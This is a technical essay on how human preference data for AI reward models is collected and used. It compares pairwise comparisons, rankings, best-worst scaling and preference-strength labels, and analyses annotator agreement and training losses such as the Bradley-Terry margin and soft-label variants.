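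Verbosity came up in almost a quarter of the explanations, but its correlation with helpfulness was only 0.06. One likely reason is that detail raises a response's helpfulness rating on some prompts and lowers it on others, so the effects cancel out on average. If so, any single weight for verbosity would be wrong for many prompts.

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts scores for a range of qualities and uses a small additional network to learn how much each one should count for a given prompt. In results listed by Wang and colleagues, ArmoRM scored 90.8 on RewardBench with 8 billion parameters, against 88.8 for their own 70-billion-parameter model. But ArmoRM was also trained on data generated with GPT-4, so the score does not show how much the learned weights contributed.

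Annotators can also identify where each fault occurs. For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), they marked the faulty passages in long answers and said whether each was irrelevant, factually wrong or incomplete. Training can then penalize the assistant at the point of the mistake, whereas a correctness score of 2 applies to the whole response. This is more work for annotators, who must find the error rather than just suspect there is one.

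Other datasets separate only the qualities most likely to conflict. The PKU data from Peking University have one label for helpfulness and another for safety. A refusal to explain how to pick a lock might do well on safety and badly on helpfulness, and a single overall preference would hide that conflict. With separate labels, the developer has to decide how to resolve it. A weighted sum may work poorly because a dangerous answer can still score well if it is helpful enough.

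### Checking constraints before choosing

One alternative is to tell annotators which qualities take priority. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators comparing responses were to prioritise following instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. The annotator combines the qualities, so the developer doesn't have to choose weights for them, but can't change the balance later without collecting new labels.

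*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar order in both the annotation screen and the reward for the AI search assistant of RedNote, a large Chinese social platform. Expert annotators first check each response separately against basic requirements such as factual accuracy, safety and correct format. They then compare the responses side by side and choose the better one overall. The separate checks suit questions with a definite answer, while the comparison covers qualities such as usefulness, which are harder to judge in isolation.

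The team uses the experts' labels to calibrate a set of AI judges rather than to train the assistant directly. During training, these judges score the assistant's responses alongside some fixed rules. To reduce the risk that experts simply accept an AI judge's reasoning, one group scores responses without seeing it and another scores them with it. Senior experts settle disagreements between the two groups.

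The training reward multiplies two numbers. One is a weighted average U of the quality scores. The other is a gate B, based on the m constraint scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{reward} = B \times U, \qquad B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + 0.01}{1.01}\right)^{1/m}$$

A response that passes every constraint has B = 1 and keeps its full quality score. The 0.01 stops the gate from reaching zero, which would make training unstable.

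Wu and colleagues list nine constraints. If a response fails one completely and passes the other eight, B is about 0.60. With a quality score of 0.9, its reward is 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, so it loses to a response that passes everything and has a quality score of 0.6. If B were a plain average of the constraints, it would be 0.89, and the flawed response would win by 0.80 to 0.60. The gate is still weaker than a veto. With a quality score above 0.6, the response that passes everything would outscore any response that completely fails a constraint, but at 0.5 it would lose to the flawed one. Adding more constraints would also weaken the penalty for failing any single one.

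The team compared this reward with a plain weighted sum of the same scores. The gated version did better in six of seven categories, including hallucination (0.984 against 0.971) and use of evidence (0.709 against 0.586). These scores came from the same AI judges that had supplied the training reward, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Human experts also preferred the gated version to the alternatives in a blind comparison of answers to 1,000 queries.

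The full scoring system matched experts' overall choices on 86.5% of 2,800 pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 70.9% for a language model trained to reason before scoring and 72.1% for a system that wrote a checklist of criteria for each query. The checklist system also split quality into separate parts, but it did only slightly better than the model without a checklist. Wu and colleagues attribute the full system's lead to repeated calibration against expert labels, which the checklist system lacked.

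## Is it better to compare two responses or to rank many?

Ranking several responses at once produces more comparisons from each prompt than comparing two. OpenAI's researchers chose rankings for InstructGPT to speed up data collection, as they explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Each ranking of nine responses gave them up to 36 pairs, and they ended up with about ten times as many pairs as prompts.

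### Why 36 pairs are not 36 separate judgments

At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together and trained the reward model on them one by one. The model overfitted within a single pass through the data, learning the training examples too closely to predict new ones well. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on each response eight times. Repeated data had already caused overfitting in their other runs.

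They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch. The model scores each of the nine responses once, and those scores give the loss for all 36 pairs. Training updates the model on the average of the 36 losses, so a prompt with nine responses counts no more than a prompt with four. Keeping the pairs together made the reward model much more accurate on new data. It also saved computing power because the model no longer had to process each response eight times.

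Pairs from the same ranking still depend on each other when they are kept together. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C, so that pair adds no new judgment. One mistake can also affect several pairs. An annotator who overlooks an error and ranks the worst of nine responses first gets all eight of its pairs wrong.

Information theory shows how much the pairs overlap. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, so six independent comparisons could carry 6 bits. But four responses can only go in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders, and a choice among 24 carries at most log₂ 24, or 4.6 bits. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, which is 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. (These figures leave out ties.)

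Ranking still collects more information for the same amount of reading. A ranking of nine responses provides up to 2.1 bits per response read, while a single comparison provides at most half a bit.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The Bradley-Terry model only covers pairs. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to whole rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses, the probability of the order A, B, C is

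$$P(A, B, C) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)} + e^{r(C)}} \times \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(B)} + e^{r(C)}}$$

With only two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose a reward model gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. The chance that the annotator picks A first is 0.67, and the chance of then picking B over C is 0.73. Their product, 0.49, is the probability of the whole ranking, which gives a loss of 0.72. InstructGPT's method instead splits the ranking into three pairs, with probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88. The pairs' losses add up to 0.75, which is nearly the same.

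The two methods differ more when the annotator's ranking is unexpected. If the annotator ranks the responses C, B, A, the Plackett-Luce loss is 3.72 and the three pair losses add up to 4.75. Splitting the ranking into pairs overstates the evidence because it treats the three results as independent, although the third follows from the other two. It also allows for cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, which no ranking can contain. With these scores, three independent comparisons would form a cycle 13% of the time.

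### Does it help to train on the whole ranking?

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two methods mathematically. It assumes that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model and that a response's true score is a weighted sum of known features. Under those assumptions, both methods find the right weights given enough data, so InstructGPT's shortcut is sound. But with large amounts of data, the Plackett-Luce loss gives more precise estimates from the same rankings. In a simulation with up to 500 rankings, it had the smaller error whether each ranking contained four or nine responses, and its advantage was larger with nine.

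The simulation used only three features, and its artificial annotators followed the model exactly. A real reward model also changes its features as it trains, which the theory does not cover.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that accurate estimates do not guarantee a good choice of response. An assistant that picks the highest-scoring response may pick one that is unlike almost anything in the data, so its score is mostly a guess. They constructed a case with four options where the assistant keeps losing reward however many comparisons it learns from. They solve this by lowering the scores of responses that the data covers poorly. The same problem can occur with longer rankings, so asking for more responses per prompt does not remove the need for this correction.

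Experiments with language models give less support to the Plackett-Luce loss. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of training an assistant directly on ranked lists, including DPO on all the pairs and a Plackett-Luce version of it. A small language model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a larger model trained on human comparisons labelled them. Both versions of DPO did better with lists of more than two responses, but the researchers class the Plackett-Luce loss among the ineffective ways to use a ranking.

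Their own method, LiPO-λ, goes back to pairs but gives them different weights. Each response has a label y between 0 and 1, based on how often it should beat the others, and a position p in the ranking that the assistant being trained currently produces. The weight for a pair of responses i and j is

$$\text{weight} = \left|2^{y_i} - 2^{y_j}\right| \times \left|\frac{1}{\log(1 + p_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1 + p_j)}\right|$$

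LiPO-λ gives a pair of responses more weight if their labels are far apart or if swapping them would change the top of the list. For example, one list of three responses might have labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and another might have labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The Plackett-Luce loss treats both lists the same because their labels put the responses in the same order. If the assistant also ranks both lists in the same order, LiPO-λ gives the pair of best and worst responses about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second.

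LiPO-λ clearly outperformed both versions of DPO and kept improving as the lists got longer. But a human ranking doesn't contain such detailed labels. To use the human rankings in the OpenAssistant dataset, Liu and colleagues had to derive labels from the order alone, which spaces neighbouring responses equally whether the annotator saw a large difference or hardly any. LiPO-λ still outperformed the other methods on that dataset, so weighting by position probably helps too.

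### Asking for part of a ranking

Annotators can pick only the best response, as Ziegler and colleagues' annotators did, or the best and the worst, instead of ranking them all.

| Task | Possible answers | Information, at most | Pairs settled | Bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two | 2 | 1 bit | 1 of 1 | 0.5 |
| Choose the best of four | 4 | 2 bits | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
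| Choose the best and worst of four | 12 | 3.6 bits | 5 of 6 | 0.9 |
| Rank four | 24 | 4.6 bits | 6 of 6 | 1.1 |
| Rank nine | 362,880 | 18.5 bits | 36 of 36 | 2.1 |

Choosing the best of four responses gives no more information per response than choosing the better of two. It only saves time on reading prompts, which matters most when prompts are long, like the articles Ziegler and colleagues' annotators had to read before judging summaries.

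Choosing the best and the worst is called best-worst scaling. With four responses, it leaves only the order of the middle two unknown. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared it with a rating scale on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowd workers either rated how positive or negative each term was, from −4 to 4, or picked the most positive and most negative of four terms. A term's best-worst score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

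The researchers collected about 64,000 answers in each format, split each set randomly in half, and measured how closely the two halves' rankings of the terms agreed. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was much larger for confusing phrases, such as positive phrases with a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

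Best-worst scaling also reached a correlation of 0.95 with only 30% as many answers as rating scales required. But workers read four terms for each best-worst answer and one for each rating, so best-worst scaling needed about 12 readings per term, compared with 10 for ratings. The extra reading hardly matters for a word list, because a word takes almost no time to read. With long responses from an AI assistant, reading is probably most of the work, so the advantage of needing fewer answers could disappear.

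Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not compare best-worst scaling with pairwise comparison. Their workers also saw each term in eight different sets of four, which connected all the terms in one ranking, whereas responses to different prompts usually have no such connection. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) extended the method to whole tweets, which are still much shorter than most assistant responses.

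In another format, annotators compare groups. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes interactive groupwise comparison, a system for agents learning to move in a simulation. The software sorts the agents' behaviours by similarity and displays them on a circular chart. Annotators select two groups, watch them side by side, and choose the better one. The software then draws pairs from the two groups to train the reward model.

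If each group contained ten behaviours, one choice could supply up to 100 pairs. These pairs would be reliable only if nearly every behaviour in the chosen group was better than those in the other. Shi gives no figures for the time saved or the accuracy of the labels. The format may be harder to use for text, since people can watch several movements at once but have to read responses one at a time. The three text interfaces in Shi's overview all collect either pairs or an ordinary ranking.

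### What long rankings demand of annotators

Annotators for InstructGPT sometimes ranked nine responses at once, which meant keeping a lot in mind. Zhu and colleagues cite research on the limits of human memory, including a 2003 recommendation by Saaty and Ozdemir to compare no more than seven options. Each InstructGPT response could be about 750 words long, so nine could total nearly 7,000 words. Rating each response before ranking them probably helped, because annotators could rely on their ratings instead of remembering every response.

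The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues' annotators agreed 72% of the time on pairs of summaries, so there is no obvious sign that ranking made the labels less reliable. But the tasks and annotators were different, and the 73% combines all positions in the ranking. Annotators may choose first and last place carefully and put the rest in a rough order. The Plackett-Luce model allows for mistakes between responses with similar scores, but not for annotators taking less care over fifth place than over first. If they do take less care, some of the extra information in a long ranking is noise, and best-worst scaling would avoid most of that noise.

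A ranking also can't record a circular preference. Someone might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. An annotator who judges each pair separately can record all three preferences, but one who ranks the responses has to contradict at least one of them. Even when separate judgments reveal a circle, neither the Bradley-Terry nor the Plackett-Luce model can represent it. A dataset with only two responses per prompt can't reveal circles.

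### Getting more out of each pair

Developers can also keep the simpler task and choose the pairs more carefully. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated this with 100 items of known quality. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items randomly in the first round and uses the results to find pairs whose outcome is hard to predict in later rounds. It scores each possible comparison as p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that one item wins. An even match scores 0.25, and a match with a 90% favourite scores 0.09.

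Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to estimate the items' quality more accurately than Swiss InfoGain did. The other experiment seems to put Swiss InfoGain's budget at only about 550 comparisons, so it is unclear exactly how many comparisons it saves.

The simulation had no human participants, and its data were unlike most training data for assistants. There are only 4,950 pairs among 100 items, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair three or four times on average. A reward model is usually trained on a few comparisons per response at most, and it has to score responses that were not in its training data. Adaptive pairing also slows collection, because the developer needs the results of one round before choosing the next pairs, whereas random pairs can all be chosen in advance.

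*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to language models by alternating between labelling and training. Its method targets pairs that the model orders confidently but wrongly, rather than evenly matched pairs. Either strategy could be useful, since labelling an evenly matched pair resolves uncertainty about the order, and labelling a confidently misordered pair reveals an error the model would otherwise keep making.

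Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, question whether both responses need to answer the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require it. For example, an annotator could judge whether one response answers a history question better than another answers a request for a recipe.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that comparing responses to different prompts would reduce labelling errors. Two responses by the same model to the same prompt are often similar in quality, and annotators make more mistakes when the difference is small. Average quality also varies between prompts, so responses to different prompts tend to be further apart in quality. In one of the paper's examples, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly when the responses to a prompt vary little in quality,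 and 78% when the spread is twice as wide.

Sun and colleagues tested this with six language models and 40,000 comparisons for each reward model. Comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the two responses to each prompt were similar. When the researchers used the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training on same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model. When they used the best and worst of ten, comparing across prompts made little difference. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in quality as the two middle responses, which suggests that ordinary datasets could benefit from comparisons across prompts.

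A reward model learns more from two responses that differ more, but only until the result becomes obvious. This seems to contradict Swiss InfoGain, which selects evenly matched pairs. The best pairs are probably different enough for annotators to judge correctly, but close enough that the model can't already predict which response they will prefer.

The main weakness of the cross-prompt experiments is that another reward model supplied the labels. That model already scores every response on one scale, so it can compare a history answer with a recipe as easily as it can compare two recipes. People would have to read two prompts and might not share a standard for judging such different tasks. Some of the difference in quality would also come from the prompts, and knowing that assistants answer history questions better than they write recipes doesn't help a developer choose between two recipes.

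### Why did later datasets go back to pairs?

Rankings did not become the standard after InstructGPT. Anthropic's early data, the *Llama 2* and *Llama 3* data and NVIDIA's preference datasets all use comparisons of two responses. Meta's developers chose pairs for *Llama 2* mainly to collect as wide a variety of prompts as possible. An annotator who reads 36 responses can rank 9 responses to each of 4 prompts or compare 2 responses to each of 18. The rankings provide up to 74 bits of information and the comparisons at most 18, but the comparisons train the reward model on more than four times as many prompts.

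Other reasons are plausible, but they are inferences from how teams collected their data. Anthropic's annotators were in a live conversation, and ranking nine responses at every turn would have made the conversation very slow. Recording preference strength, as Meta and NVIDIA did, takes one extra answer for a pair, but a ranking of nine would need at least eight, one for each pair of adjacent responses. Explanations like those NVIDIA collected are also much easier to write for two responses than for nine.

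Training methods may also have encouraged the change. Liu and colleagues observe that nearly all popular methods for training assistants on preferences work with pairs. This explanation is weaker, because developers can split any ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did.

None of these reasons implies that comparing pairs produces a better reward model from the same amount of annotator time. Longer lists helped every version of DPO that Liu and colleagues tested, though most of their labels came from a model, which does not tire when comparing eight responses.

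## What does "slightly better" measure, and how reliably?

Annotators who pick the better of two responses give at most 1 bit of information. If they also choose one of three strengths for that preference, they give up to 2.6 bits without any extra reading. The additional information is useful only if annotators mean roughly the same thing by each strength.

### The scales in use

Bai and colleagues gave annotators eight buttons, four strengths of preference in each direction. The annotators largely decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. For *Llama 2*, annotators chose a response and rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

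For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues defined three levels of preference for either response. "Slightly better" is for minor differences and matters of personal preference, and annotators should not use it if the responses differ in correctness or in how well they follow instructions. "Better" is mainly for when one response is clearly better but the other is still acceptable. "Much better" applies when only one response is correct, only one follows the instructions, or the two differ greatly in readability and formatting.

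Annotators who see no other difference should pick the shorter response. Because there is no tie option, "slightly better" can mean a small improvement, personal taste or no real preference.

### Three possible meanings

A strength label could record the size of the difference in quality, the annotator's confidence in the choice, or the share of people who would choose the same response. These are often but not always correlated.

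One prompt in the data studied in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". Suppose an annotator compares two poems written for this prompt and loves one but dislikes the other, while other people are evenly split. The same annotator then compares two long biographies that are identical except that one gives the wrong birth year. The annotator has looked up the date and is certain of it, but the error hardly affects the biography's usefulness.

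| What the label records | The two poems | The two biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the difference | Much better | Slightly better |
| Annotator's confidence | Much better | Much better |
| Share of people who would agree | Slightly better | Much better |

Wang and colleagues' guidelines come closest to the last row. They put matters of personal preference under "slightly better" and don't allow that label when the responses differ in correctness. The annotator decides whether one wrong date makes a whole biography incorrect and so calls for "much better".

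However, the guidelines don't follow this meaning consistently. They allow "much better" for major differences in formatting, which people often disagree about. Formatting contributed to 20% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified in one dataset and 32% in another.

The lowest label in *Llama 2*, "negligibly better / unsure", combines two of the meanings, because "negligibly better" describes the size of a difference and "unsure" describes confidence. The annotator with the biographies might choose it because the difference is tiny, despite being completely sure which one is better. OpenAI's early summarization work avoided this problem by asking annotators only how confident they were. A guideline could also define levels by how many other people would agree, for example by reserving one for choices that 75% of people would share.

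The Bradley-Terry model cannot separate the size of a difference from the share of people who agree, because it calculates one from the other. A score gap of 2 always means that 88% of people prefer the higher-scored response. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a version that adds a noise level q for each prompt:

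$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))/q}}$$

If the poems differ by 2 and the noise q is 4, only 62% of people prefer the better poem, whereas 88% prefer the better biography if the biographies differ by just 0.5 but q is 0.25. Choices alone reveal only the ratio of the gap to the noise, since doubling both leaves every probability the same. Strength labels could help separate the two, but only if developers know which of the three meanings annotators had in mind.

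Some evidence suggests that annotators' labels follow the size of the difference between responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the two helpfulness ratings differed by 3 or 4 points for 93.4% of strong preferences and by 1 point for 58.0% of slight preferences. But the same people gave the ratings and preferences in one sitting, and a factual error in a response would affect both. The figures don't show how annotators label a small difference they are sure of.

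### How much do annotators agree on strength?

Wang and colleagues calculated quadratic-weighted kappa at three stages of cleaning their data.

| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 |
| After keeping the three closest labels per pair and dropping pairs where those were more than two points apart | 0.843 |
| After also dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero | 0.878 |

The researchers call the final agreement strong and take it as a sign of reliable data. But the filters raise kappa by selecting labels that agree, as with the attribute scores in *HelpSteer2*.

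For example, if four annotators give a pair −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three closest labels are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the researchers drop the pair. If three annotators answer −1, −1 and 1, the labels are close enough to pass, but their average rounds to zero, so the last filter removes the pair. That filter removed 22% of the pairs that had passed the others.

After the filters, the remaining labels for a pair always favour the same response, because the only opposite labels within two points of each other are the two versions of "slightly better", and any mixture of those averages close to zero. The final dataset would therefore show perfect agreement on which response is better even if every annotator had chosen labels at random.

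Weighted kappa would be high as well. Suppose the remaining annotators always agree on the better response but choose among the three strengths at random. The average squared difference between two labels for the same pair is then 4/3, compared with 28/3 for two labels drawn from the whole dataset, which gives

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{4/3}{28/3} \approx 0.86$$

(The result is 0.77 if the two "slightly better" buttons count as one step apart instead of two.) The reported 0.878 is not far above this. Most of it comes from agreement on which response is better, and it is weak evidence that annotators can reliably tell "slightly better" from "better".

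The kappa of 0.489 before filtering shows that the real annotators were not answering at random, and it is also the best guide to how well a new annotator's label would match an existing one. Zhang and colleagues kept every annotation and found lower values of 0.389 for differences between ratings in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. MultiPref's annotators could call a preference slight or significant, or declare a tie.

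Filtering may still improve the training data by removing careless labels, but it also removes pairs that people honestly disagree about. Kappa can't distinguish careless labels from honest disagreement.

### The same label in different batches

Even if annotators agree with each other, a label's meaning may change from month to month. *Llama 2* reports that the share of "significantly better" labels in its data fell while the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels grew, and it attributes that growth to Meta's improving models.

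Over the same period, the developers also asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later. They brought in more annotators as the batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and the average response became about 60% longer. Harder prompts and longer responses could make annotators less certain, even when one response is much better than the other.

We can't tell from the label which explanation is right, because it covers both negligible differences and unsure annotators. There should have been more negligible differences if the models' improvement was the main cause, and more unsure annotators if the prompts were, but both may have happened. Asking later annotators to rejudge some of the early pairs would at least show whether people's use of the scale had changed.

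### The same label from different companies

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the labels seemed to depend on which company managed the annotators. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and a company called Translated supplied them for non-English prompts. Wang and colleagues found that the combined labels from Scale AI clustered around "better" for one response or the other. Those from Translated clustered around zero, which means that annotators chose weak preferences or disagreed about which response was better.

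The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations from before April 2023, when models were weaker and people may have given them easier tasks.

Neither explanation fits all the data by itself:

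| Data | Company | Source of prompts | Where labels cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | "Better" on each side |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, coding | Scale AI | ShareGPT | "Better" on each side |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near zero |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Scale AI | Mostly ShareGPT | Near zero |

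If the company determined the pattern, the *HelpSteer2-Preference* labels should also cluster around "better", and if older prompts determined it, the coding labels should cluster near zero. Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects, or coding may produce clearer winners because a program often either works or doesn't. Having both companies label the same pairs would separate the effect of the annotators from that of the prompts.

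A rough estimate suggests that annotators agreed about as closely on multilingual prompts as on general ones, although their multilingual labels were weaker. Weighted kappa was lower for multilingual prompts (0.857, compared with 0.896 for general ones), but kappa also depends on how widely the labels are spread. The average squared difference between two annotators, roughly estimated from the spread of the combined labels, was 0.83 for multilingual prompts and 0.87 for general ones. A company whose annotators give stronger labels can therefore report a higher kappa even if they agree no more closely.

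A developer who combines data from several batches or companies should not assume that "slightly better" means the same size of difference in all of them. Individual annotators also use scales differently, but adjusting for that would not account for a change in the prompts.

### Does a strong preference mean that others would agree?

If the strength of a preference reflects the share of people who would agree with it, a second annotator should choose the same response more often when the first annotator's preference is strong. *Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed more when the responses were more distinct.

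The accuracy of its reward model gives an indirect measure, since the model learned from many annotators and was then tested on choices it had not seen. On helpfulness data, it correctly predicted 80.7% of the "significantly better" choices, 67.5% of "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better / unsure". The pattern was nearly the same when the developers trained the model without the strength labels. Judging by this model, a choice with the lowest label is almost no guide to what other people would choose. The model also got about one in five "significantly better" choices wrong, though some of those errors may reflect the model's limitations rather than disagreement between people.

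*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found a similar pattern using preference strengths estimated from reward models. The researchers trained ten models on the same comparisons in different orders, then averaged the gaps between the scores the models gave the two responses in each comparison. The larger the average gap in favour of the annotators' choice, the more often GPT-4 made the same choice. This supports a link between the size of a difference and agreement, but the annotators had not stated how strong their preferences were.

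Strong preferences can also conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of MultiPref pairs, at least one annotator called the first response significantly better and at least one other called the second significantly better. In HelpSteer2, 15% of pairs had ratings that differed by at least two points in opposite directions.

Mistakes probably explain only some of these conflicts. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disagreements of all kinds from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The length and detail of the responses played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, personal taste in 14% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. Disagreements like those over the poems and the biographies therefore occur in real data. Annotators can disagree even when a response contains a factual error, because some miss it and others think it matters less.

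Khorasani and colleagues tested the link between strength and agreement more directly on *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They set aside one annotator's label for a pair and, when the other annotators all favoured the same response, checked whether that annotator had favoured it too.

| Average strength of the other labels | Labels tested | Annotator favoured the same response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
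| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The researchers conclude that stronger labels predict more reproducible choices, provided the other annotators agree. They warn that the result doesn't show that the strengths are evenly spaced or measure confidence.

A more serious problem is that the dataset had already been filtered in nearly the same way as *HelpSteer2-Preference*. If two annotators call response A "better", a third who finds B even slightly better is three points away. The filter would have removed either that label or the whole pair, so the two upper groups could only score 100%.

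The filter allows only one kind of disagreement, in which two annotators slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other. These cases always fall in the lowest group. The published counts imply 118 of them, which matches the number of disagreements found in that group. The audit therefore measures the effect of the filter and cannot show whether preference strength predicts agreement among annotators in general.

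The October 2026 study *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether people repeat their own preference judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and one answer in each pair drew on personal details they had supplied. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 comparisons again. They favoured the same response in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called one response "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called one "slightly better".

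The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use and kept only 291 clear preferences out of 673. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference in consistency could easily have arisen by chance in so small a sample. The scale also makes strong preferences look more consistent. Moving one step from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as inconsistent, but moving one step from "much better" to "slightly better" does not.

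A better test would repeat Khorasani and colleagues' audit on labels that were not filtered for agreement. This is now possible without new annotation because Zhang and colleagues have released the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the pairs on which annotators disagreed. MultiPref is better suited to this test because its annotators stated the strength of each preference directly.

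## How should preference strength enter the training loss?

Developers who collect strength labels can ignore them, use them to choose which pairs to train on, or build them into the loss. Building them into the loss requires converting labels such as "slightly better" into numbers. Annotators use these labels inconsistently, and the choice of loss determines how much an inconsistent label can distort the reward model.

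### One comparison under four losses

Suppose an annotator calls response A "much better" than response B, which is a strength of 3 on the *HelpSteer2-Preference* scale, and the reward model scores A only 1 point higher than B. The standard loss is 0.31, the same as it would be if the annotator had called A only slightly better.

For *Llama 2*, Meta's developers subtracted a margin m from the score gap:

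$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(\text{gap} - m), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Subtracting a margin of 3 turns the gap of 1 into −2. The loss is then 2.13, the same as the standard loss when the model scores B 2 points above A.

Wang and colleagues moved the strength outside the logarithm and called the result scaled Bradley-Terry:

$$\text{loss} = -m \log \sigma(\text{gap})$$

Here the loss is 3 × 0.31, or 0.94. The effect is like putting three copies of the pair into the training data.

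Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, a different team from the one behind LiPO, use a soft label z between 0 and 1:

$$\text{loss} = -z \log \sigma(\text{gap}) - (1 - z) \log \sigma(-\text{gap})$$

A soft label of 0.75 counts as three quarters of a vote for A and one quarter of a vote for B. The loss is lowest when the model gives A a 75% chance of winning, which happens when A's score exceeds B's by ln 3, or about 1.10. A wider gap raises the loss. In one scheme, 0.75 stands for "slightly better" and the strongest label gets a 1, which gives the standard loss (0.31 at a gap of 1). A developer who thought 5% of people would disagree with the strongest label could use 0.95 instead, and the best gap would be 2.94.

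The slope of the loss matters more than its size, because the slope determines how strongly training changes the gap. The table shows the slope for a "much better" pair at three gaps. Higher numbers mean training widens the gap more strongly.

| Model's current gap | Standard | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 | Soft label of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (prefers the wrong response) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
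| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

At a gap of 1, the margin and the weight have nearly the same effect, although one loss is more than twice the other. Their effects differ much more at other gaps. The weight concentrates training on pairs the model gets wrong, while the margin keeps widening gaps that are already in the right direction.

Wang and colleagues worry that a high margin loss on a correct prediction could lead the model away from that prediction. This can't happen for a single pair, because the margin loss always falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The margin could still do harm indirectly, because all pairs share the same model parameters and widening the score gap in a correctly ranked pair may disturb the scores of other responses.

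### What the numbers assume

A margin is measured in the reward model's own score units, so the developer has to guess how many units "much better" should correspond to. The margin also sets no upper limit on the gap between the two responses' scores. With a margin of 1 for "slightly better", the loss keeps falling as the gap grows to 2, 5 or 10, so the model never learns from the label that a difference is small.

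Margins also stretch the scores when annotators disagree. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A, 25% prefer B, and they all give the same strength. Setting the slope of the average loss to zero gives the best-fitting gap:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\left(e^{m} + \sqrt{e^{2m} + 3}\right)$$

Without a margin, the gap between the scores is 1.10, from which the Bradley-Terry formula correctly predicts that 75% of people will prefer A. A margin of 1 widens the gap to 1.78, which implies 86%, and a margin of 3 widens it to 3.70, which implies 98%. A model trained with margins can still rank responses correctly, but its scores overstate how many people would agree with the ranking.

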